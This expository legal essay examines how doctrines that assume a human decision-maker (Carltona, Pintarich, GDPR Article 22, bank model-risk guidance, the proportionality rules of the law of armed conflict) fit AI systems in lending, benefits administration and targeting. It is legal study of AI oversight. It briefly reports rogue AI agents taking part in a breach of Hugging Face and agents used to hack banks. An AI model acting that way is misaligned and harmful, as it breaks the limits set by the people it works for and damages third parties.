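# Laws that assume human oversight: finance, public administration and military command under advanced AI

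## What the law assumes about the people who decide

In law, human oversight is the set of duties that put a person in charge of a decision, with the power to make it, the ability to explain it and responsibility for it afterwards. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiators built such duties into three fields long before machines could make many of the decisions. Financial regulation governs how banks lend and trade. Administrative law governs how public agencies use their powers, such as the power to grant or withdraw a benefit. The law of armed conflict, together with each state's own military law, governs whom commanders may attack and how. In all three fields, staff now act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI), and some systems act without waiting for staff. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, explain why this is difficult for the law in *Agentic AI Is acting,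 but the law still assumes humans*. An organisation can normally explain an event because a person approved it, and they write that rules on authority, negligence, record-keeping and liability depend on that person having been there.

### Three decisions on accurate advice

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The bank has tested the model well. Among past borrowers it gave a one-in-five chance of default, close to one in five defaulted. A shop owner applies and the model gives her a one-in-five chance, which is above the bank's cut-off, so a loan officer refuses her. The refusal letter has to give reasons, so the officer picks "insufficient income" from a menu. But the score came from several hundred data items in combination, and nobody at the bank knows whether income mattered. Lending law assumes here that people understand a tool before they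 use it and that they can give reasons for what they decide. The bank partly meets the first assumption, since testing is one kind of understanding, but it does not meet the second.

Suppose an agency that pays a disability benefit uses a system to compare payroll records with its list of claimants. The system correctly finds that one man earns more than the rules allow, and it stops his payment at two in the morning. By the time he gets through to the agency, his rent is overdue. The statute gives the power to stop a benefit to a designated officer, but no officer had opened the file. So no authorised person made the decision, and no one was in a position to intervene in time.

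In the last case, an air force uses a system that picks out military targets from drone video. The system correctly identifies a building as an enemy command post and estimates that an attack would kill three civilians. An officer with forty targets to review that hour approves the strike in twenty seconds, and three civilians die. The law of armed conflict requires a judgement about whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive for the military advantage, and it is hard to say when in those twenty seconds anyone made it. If a prosecutor asks who thought three deaths acceptable, the officer will point to the system and its developers will point to the officer. The law assumes here that a person weighs competing values and that someone answers for the result.

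Each of the six has legal rules behind it, though not in every field.

| Assumption | Finance | Public administration | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised person decides | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22: limits on decisions by automated means alone | *Carltona* principle (England, 1943): officials may decide in a minister's name | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 57: duties on those who plan or decide on an attack |
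| People understand the tool before use | US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk | US budget office policy: testing of "high-impact" AI before deployment | Additional Protocol I, Article 36: legal review of new weapons |
| Someone can give reasons | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: specific reasons for a refusal | US Administrative Procedure Act: a statement of the grounds for a denial | |
| A person weighs competing values | | English rule against fettering discretion | Additional Protocol I, Article 51: proportionality |
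| Someone can intervene in time | EU rules on algorithmic trading: a function that cancels all orders at once | *Goldberg v. Kelly* (US Supreme Court, 1970): a hearing before welfare payments stop | Additional Protocol I, Article 57: duty to cancel or suspend an attack |
| Someone answers for the result | UK senior managers regime | English tort of misfeasance in public office | Rome Statute, Article 28: command responsibility |

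The two gaps reflect real differences between the fields. A commander does not have to give reasons to the people under attack. A US lender must give the applicant reasons, but it may decide the application by a statistical score, and no general rule requires anyone to weigh the applicant's need for the money against the lender's risk. No single country's law includes everything in the table. The United States, for instance, has ratified neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, though it accepts much of the targeting law as customary law.

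Supervisors have started to ask banks about several of these assumptions. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three main US bank regulators want to know what limits banks place on autonomous systems, who monitors and approves the systems' actions, whether banks can audit the decisions, whether humans remain involved in key ones, and how banks would shut a system down. The regulators are still gathering information and have not told lenders what to do.

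### Who acts, and who can follow

Decision support is AI output that informs or recommends while a person makes the formal decision. AI provided decision support in both the loan and the strike. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) describes a milder example at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where a tool uses a veteran's records to fill in answers on toxic-exposure forms and a claims processor completes the form.

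The label matters because lighter duties can come with it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, classes a use of AI as high-impact when its output can serve as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Those uses need impact assessments, trained staff, fail-safes and a route of appeal. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the Department of Homeland Security downgraded a database of visa applicants, saying that it works as an advanced search function and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. Immigration officers use the database, with facial recognition, to detect fraud. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge* (Chesterman, 2022) notes that lawyers commonly accept machines that retrieve information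 but worry about machines that exercise judgement, and doubts that this distinction holds when the information is central to the decision. A fraud match on a visa application seems to be such a case.

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. At the benefits agency, the payment would have continued until an officer in the loop approved the stop, whereas an officer on the loop would have had to notice the stop at two in the morning. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person is paying attention. Artzt and deVadoss would call oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs.

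Human oversight requires paid staff time. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. In the military, the problem is more often that people have too little time to decide. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

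An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company founder who sets one agent to scrape websites for market research, another to search patent databases and a third to prepare forecasts for investors, with no human oversight after the first instructions. Any of the three might break the law (a website's terms of service, someone's patent, the rules on misrepresentation) through a step that no person chose. In finance, *The Mills Review* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of UK firms, describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. An agent can also provide decision support, leaving the decision to a person. For example, a bank can have an agent collect documents from a dozen databases and then give a loan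 officer a recommendation.

Opacity means that people cannot trace why a system produced an output, even with full access to it. A contract or court order can end secrecy, such as a supplier's refusal to show a bank its model, but a large model stays opaque even to engineers who can inspect every number inside it. Banks have to deal with both. When the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms on AI, reliance on vendors' assurances and contract terms was 81% for the most important systems from outside suppliers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

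### What AI does in late 2026, and who uses it

The strongest systems now complete long pieces of skilled work with little supervision. Kolt's main example is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that does software engineering normally done by skilled engineers, and Reuters reports that banks are dealing with IT weaknesses flagged by Mythos, another Anthropic system. Adoption in finance is wide, but firms delegate little. Of 196 firms in the UK survey, published in October 2026, 86% use AI. Among the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than one in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate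 payments. These figures describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Among US agencies, Veterans Affairs lists 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact, and Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment. The US Defense Department counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force. Its Maven system identifies objects in imagery and video in near real time, and US forces have used it for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that a newer tool, built on agents, is meant to give commanders fresh target options "within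 seconds". All these inventories count uses rather than decisions, so they don't show how many refusals, stopped benefits or strikes began with a machine's output.

### A good outcome and a lawful decision

A system works as intended when it meets its tested specification, with no malfunction, misuse or hidden aim. Meeting that specification is mostly a matter of averages. Of every hundred applicants with the shop owner's score, about twenty would default and eighty would repay. The bank refuses all hundred, but the model has made no error about any of them because it gave only a probability. The Veterans Affairs form-filling tool has a reported accuracy of 98.12% and has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If that rate applies form by form, roughly 3,400 of them reached a claims processor with an error, even though the tool was working as intended.

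Malfunction and misuse are separate problems. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Homeland Security News Wire treats the episode as a warning about mixing intelligence with open-source data. The security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks, and Reuters also reports that rogue agents developed by OpenAI took part in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In events like these, a lawyer can look for a defect, a culprit, or a control that somebody failed to install, whereas the loan model, the benefits system and the targeting system would each pass an engineer's inspection.

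The legal defects would remain even if all three decisions were correct. The claimant earned too much, but the officer named in the statute never made the decision. A court could set it aside on that ground without disputing his earnings, although some courts withhold a remedy where the result would plainly have been the same. Refusing the shop owner may have been sensible, but the reason she was given was not the real one, so she cannot contest or correct the actual basis for the refusal. The building was a command post, but no one can name the person who judged three deaths acceptable.

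Chesterman argues that judges who rely on opaque systems when they pass sentence abdicate their function, even if the recommendation is correct, because the reliance itself is illegitimate. For some questions, he argues, the answer matters less than how and why it was reached and whom the people affected can hold to account. Kolt expects advanced agents to unsettle legal theory and doctrine for a related reason, since both often base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

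Chesterman accepts that for many questions the right answer is enough. Speed cameras record offences and issue fines automatically, under rules so clear that law schools rarely teach them, and doctors routinely prescribe treatments that nobody can fully explain. The stopped benefit has much in common with the speeding fine, because both were triggered when a number went over a threshold. Even for speeding, many places allow a driver a "reasonable excuse", which somebody has to hear. The strike is nothing like the fine, because no instrument measures whether civilian deaths are excessive. The loan falls between the two, which is why lawyers disagree about it.

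Regulators instead hold the organisation responsible whatever its software does. Legal 500 reports that four UK regulators, including the FCA, said on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out in November that people have always delegated to agents whose aims might differ from their own, and he did not call for new regulations. The FCA's chief data officer said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. This largely settles who is liable, but it does much less for the shop owner, who still does not know why the bank refused her. The word "wrongdoing" also does not fit well when the model passed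 every test and the staff followed every procedure.

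## The rule that an authorised person must make the decision

The man whose disability benefit stopped at two in the morning can challenge the decision because no authorised officer made it. Under a basic rule of public law, a public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and a statute usually names who holds each power.

### How a minister's power reaches an official

Parliament tends to give powers to ministers, who cannot personally decide thousands of cases. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had written to a food company to requisition its factory for the war effort, and the company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. The court rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that officials may act for ministers because ministers have too many functions to perform them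 all personally. He added that a minister who leaves important work to someone too junior must answer for it to Parliament.

According to Illingworth's *Medieval institutions*, the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, which distinguishes this arrangement from ordinary delegation. Bodies outside central government usually need express permission to delegate. English councils, for example, rely mainly on the Local Government Act 1972, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives*. That Act lets a council hand a function to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and a computer is none of these.

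Mistakes about who holds a power can matter decades later. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

Software fits badly into this chain. Unlike an official, it has no post, and no rank that suits it to some decisions and not others. It refers a troubling file to a superior only if its designers foresaw the trouble. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers not to assume that *Carltona* extends to an automated system, or that a power to delegate to a person covers a machine. He sees little difficulty where an official actively uses AI as an aid, but has doubts about systems that decide individual cases while people only supervise.

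But there is a respectable argument for letting ministers delegate decisions to programs. Lord Greene's point that one person cannot decide everything is at least as true now, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler describes a doctrine that already permits a great deal of delegation, and asks whether it still suits public bodies that use algorithms.

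### A letter that nobody read

An Australian case shows what can happen when a court requires a decision to involve human thought. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official with the authority to cancel it entered a few details into a template, and a computer system generated and sent a letter. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. The official had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then treated the request to cancel the interest as still undecided, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

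If the letter was a decision, the office had already used its power and could not decide again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the two judges in the majority agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment settled the whole debt. They still ruled against him, because a decision to cancel interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval for any sum above A$75,000. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would probably be rare.

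Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the usual expectation that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would see the result as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter it had sent by citing an official's private thoughts, harming the taxpayer and perhaps the bank that lent him money. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

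The majority's test can help or hurt the citizen. No officer reached a conclusion about the disability claimant, so he could argue that the agency never decided to stop his payment. But if the same system had sent him a letter granting a higher benefit, the agency could use the test to take the money back. The test's scope is also unclear. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue, and neither side had disputed that cancelling the interest required a decision.

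### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid argument over whether a computer's output is an official's decision by declaring that it counts as one. Australia has done this since 2001. Section 6A of its social security administration law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields such as migration, biosecurity and aged care.

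OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, sets out its standard approach in *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). A system may make a statutory decision only with express legislative authority, and the law must name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. (The guidance also allows the agency itself to be named where it is a separate legal entity, which is hard to reconcile with "natural person".) Such a provision gives the claimant a decision to challenge and someone to name in the challenge, but the person named need not have thought about the case. That may not matter when the system only works out a rate of payment from a formula, but it matters more when the statute calls for judgement, for instance on whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work. The guidance does not rule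 out automating such a judgement, though departments must take legal advice before they ask for a provision to do so.

German law sets a firmer rule. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a machine may issue an administrative act without human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to grant a permit that the authority "may" grant. A margin of assessment is room for evaluation that courts review only lightly, and the standard example is an examiner's grade. Another provision requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automated process would miss. Separate rules for tax and social benefits allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual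 case.

Australia's software for cancelling job seekers' payments became unlawful when a 2022 amendment gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment after a missed obligation. The law had not required discretion when the software was written, and nobody added that step after the amendment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system kept cancelling payments automatically and that officials did not consider the question either. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

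A legislature can also take the discretion away. In Australia's home-care scheme, an assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers, and an algorithm then sets one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the government removed the assessor's power to override the result so that results would be consistent across thousands of cases. Aged Care Guide reports that when people asked for a review, officials upheld 92 assessments and changed or set aside 132. Most of the other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. These figures suggest that a qualified person would often have chosen differently, though they are not an error rate, because people with strong grievances are the most likely to ask for a review.

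The Ombudsman wants the law to let assessors correct mistakes themselves. He says in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* that the health department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" it had created. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, and that the minister promised a solution of his own.

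### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple automation, not advanced AI. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for the whole year. The program divided the yearly figure by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with what the person had reported.

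Suppose a woman worked for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and was unemployed for the other half, when she correctly reported no earnings and received a benefit. The program would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, counting A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefit. It would then calculate a debt, even though her reports and the tax office's total were both accurate. The government would leave it to her to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips that were several years old. Before the scheme, staff had checked mismatches like this by hand and could ask employers for records.

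In November 2019, in Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging before the scheme began.

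Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, blamed earlier uses of algorithms for taking out "the human element". In iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, he contrasts Robodebt, which was automated from the data match to the debt notice, with disability funding plans, which an official must approve. But an official's signature would not have made the Robodebt debts lawful. An authorised officer who divided annual income by 26 and signed each notice would have had no better evidence that the person owed anything. A careful officer might have noticed that the method made no sense for people with irregular work, but only if the job allowed time to check.

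The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review and published business rules, and a body to audit automated decisions. Progress has been slow. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024 and listed one among its AI priorities in July 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). A narrower reform requires privacy policies to give details of automated decisions from 10 December 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says that the framework still does not exist and that the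 government's fix for aged care covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Lending needs a different rule, because no statute names the person who must refuse a loan. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

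A lot then depends on the word "solely". The shop owner's loan officer chose a reason from a menu and refused her, so the bank could say that a person had decided. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that defence harder to use in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied banks with scores for how likely customers were to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this reading, the judges reasoned, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated. (An applicant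 may also have a right to an explanation of the score.)

The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The case involved two companies, whereas the shop owner's bank built its own model. The same reasoning seems to apply when one department produces the score and another signs the letter, but the court did not have to decide that.

The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The Act is also more permissive than the GDPR, as it generally allows automated decisions if the organisation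 provides safeguards, including human intervention on request. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

The two tests could lead to different results for the same loan. The officer might spend half an hour on the shop owner's accounts and then follow the score, as officers at her bank nearly always do. Under *SCHUFA*, the score may still count as the decision because of the weight the bank gives it. Under the UK Act, half an hour of real work may be enough to make the officer's involvement meaningful. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Sales suggests that an English court might want a public body's official to have exercised more than token oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

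### Decisions reserved for people

Governments and legislatures have insisted on human involvement in a few decisions, however good the machine is. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that no court can enforce, and a later government could drop them. The American wording is broader because it includes informing the president, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. The American commitment would therefore arguably apply to a system that warned of an incoming attack and ranked the possible responses.

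Company law reserves board decisions for people, and courts can enforce this rule. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Software therefore cannot sit on a board, but it can rank the bids for a company and draft the resolution that the directors pass. Directors must also meet a separate duty of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board approved the sale of its company after a twenty-minute presentation, and the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors, all natural persons, grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but it describes these experts as persons, so it is uncertain whether a report straight from a machine would qualify.

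### When the system chooses the options

Suppose the benefits agency now requires an officer to approve every decision to stop a payment. The system offers her three options for the disability claimant: stop the payment today, stop it in two weeks, or halve it. She reads the file for ten minutes and chooses the second. The statute also lets her continue the payment in cases of hardship, but the system ranked that option fourth and displays only the top three. The table applies each rule to a choice like hers.

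| Rule | What it requires | When a person picks from the system's list |
|---|---|---|
| *Carltona* | A suitable official acts for the minister | Satisfied |
| *Pintarich*, majority | Someone reaches a conclusion and expresses it | Satisfied |
| Section 35a | No discretion if a machine issues the whole act | Does not apply, because an official took part |
| Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Limits on a decision that is solely automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | Uncertain, because the case concerned a score and not a list |
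| UK Act of 2025 | Safeguards if no human involvement is meaningful | Uncertain, because she studied the file but saw only part of the choice |
| US nuclear statement | A human in the loop for informing and executing | Probably satisfied, unless a person must also draw up the options |
| Delaware directors | Natural persons on the board | Satisfied, subject to the duty of care |

Rules that require only an authorised person's signature would not reveal the problem, and a technical classification does only slightly better. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term trivial monitoring for cases where a person can only accept or stop a result. They distinguish this from choosing between different outcomes at the end, as a driver does when offered the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route. The officer's position is like the driver's, so on their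 definition she makes a real choice, although she never saw the hardship option. Chiodo and colleagues favour arrangements in which the person and the system go back and forth, but argue that these make it harder to explain afterwards how the result came about.

The English rule against fettering discretion is more promising for the claimant. Sales notes that an official must not refuse to consider relevant factors that an algorithm was not trained to handle. Officials may take advice, but the adviser must not dictate the result. A list that omits a lawful option comes close to dictating the result, at least if the officer has no practical way to look beyond it.

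An Australian case about human officials, *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), may be the closest precedent. The immigration minister had a personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if that was in the public interest. Daly, a scholar of administrative law, recounts that junior officials screened requests to use this power, so some never reached the minister. The High Court held that the officials had exceeded their power because they had judged the public interest themselves when they screened out requests. The same reasoning should apply if software does the screening. But most benefits decisions, unlike the one in *Davis*, are not reserved to a minister personally. The claimant would also have to find out that the system had left the hardship option off the list, and his letter will mention only the option the officer chose.

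## Rules that require a system to be understood before it is used

An officer who chooses from a system's list relies on whoever tested the system. Some rules therefore require an organisation to find out how a tool behaves before staff use it. The US budget office expects agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, but bank supervisors and military lawyers have worked out in more detail what such a check involves. They mostly had in mind tools that do not change after the check, such as a scoring formula or an artillery shell.

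### How a bank validates a credit model

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out what they expected of banks that base decisions on models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, asked banks to validate each model by checking that it performs as expected and suits its use.

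Validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, its data and the evidence for its methods. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues after launch in case customers or markets change, and the guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. All of this depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change the model.

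The model that scored the shop owner combines several hundred data items and contains no theory of lending for the validator to check. With a traditional scorecard of a dozen inputs, he could check each one against published research and common sense. Missed payments, for example, should raise the estimated risk. With this model, he can examine the data and the developers' tests, but he cannot explain why the same combination of items should still predict default next year.

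The model does better in outcomes analysis. Suppose it gave 1,000 past borrowers a one-in-five chance of default. About 200 should have defaulted, and if the defaults were independent, the count would typically vary by about 13 either way by chance. A count of 190 would be reassuring, but at 260 the bank would return the model to its developers. However, the test covers only people who received a loan, and because the bank now refuses everyone with the shop owner's score, it will not find out how many of them would have repaid.

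Ongoing monitoring has the same limitation. The validator can see whether the mix of applicants is changing and can compare the scores with another model's, but he gets no new repayment data on the applicants the bank refuses. A bank can fix this by lending to a few of them, if it is willing to lose some money. Effective challenge then depends mostly on office politics. If the validator finds that the model overstates the risk of lending to the self-employed, he needs enough standing to make the lending department change it.

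### The same steps for an agent

Suppose the bank also uses an AI agent built on another company's language model. The agent reads the shop owner's documents, emails her for whatever is missing, looks up company records and recommends a decision.

The validator has very little to examine for conceptual soundness. The supplier may not disclose its training data, and part of the agent's design is a page of instructions in ordinary English. Outcomes analysis is also harder, because he can compare a forecast with a default rate but has no such benchmark for an email or a request for documents. He can have staff redo a sample of files, but the agent may handle the same file differently tomorrow. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If the agent gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes only about 82% of files without a mistake.

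Monitoring depends on the bank knowing when the tool changes. In the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this UK group, chaired by Bank of England and FCA officials, discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A validation report can therefore describe a version that has since been replaced. Effective challenge is also weaker, because the validator cannot make the supplier retrain its model and can only press the bank to limit what the agent may do or to stop using it.

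SR 11-7 may never have covered some agents. It defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and an agent that writes emails and updates files may produce none. The regulators said banks should keep rigorous controls over more qualitative tools, but put those tools outside the guidance.

### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation but relaxes the details. It no longer calls for an annual review, and the timing of reviews now depends on the model and its use. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier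 if it considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

The most important change for the shop owner's model concerns conceptual soundness. The regulators accept that examining a model's theory may suit some models, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be "more practical" for others. An interpretability measure estimates how a model reached its output, for instance how much each input contributed. This concession is realistic because the shop owner's model contains no theory for the validator to examine. Comparison with another model is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two models trained on the same prosperous years can agree closely and both be wrong in a recession.

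SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. This relaxes supervision less than it seems to, because an existing OCC rule already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for failing to follow guidance, and regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The bigger gap is in a footnote, which excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their general risk management for these. If the shop owner's bank is large enough, it therefore has detailed guidance for its credit model, which it can test fairly well, but almost none for the agent that collected her documents and recommended a decision, even though it can barely test that agent.

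Commentators disagree about how much this matters. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that records management, procurement, legal, audit and other departments must each update their assumptions, and asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual responsible for each agent in its critical processes. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* answers that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that existing duties still apply. It also says that the old guidance focused on the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises a danger in not using models at all. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination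 guidance on credit scoring.

### Ranking systems by what they can do to people

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term Super Intelligence (SI), which has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since October and does not mean AI beyond human ability. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

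The OCC suggests that examiners rank a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments could therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

Robodebt is a good argument for ranking systems by consequence, because it needed little more than a division by 26. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model, so it would not cover a similar program at a bank, but a ranking by consequence would put that program near the top. The weakness of this approach is that a bank can rank only the consequences it foresees, and it may not foresee all the consequences of using an agent.

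Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors used to rank systems into four tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system came from. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as the lowest risk, for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2.

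The bank's agent would probably belong in Tier 1 if it refused the shop owner by itself, and in Tier 2 if it only made a recommendation to a loan officer. The lower tier makes sense only if the officer reviews the recommendation. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's caution that approval by clicking a button is not necessarily meaningful oversight. An examiner would have to find out how the officers review recommendations before accepting the bank's choice of tier.

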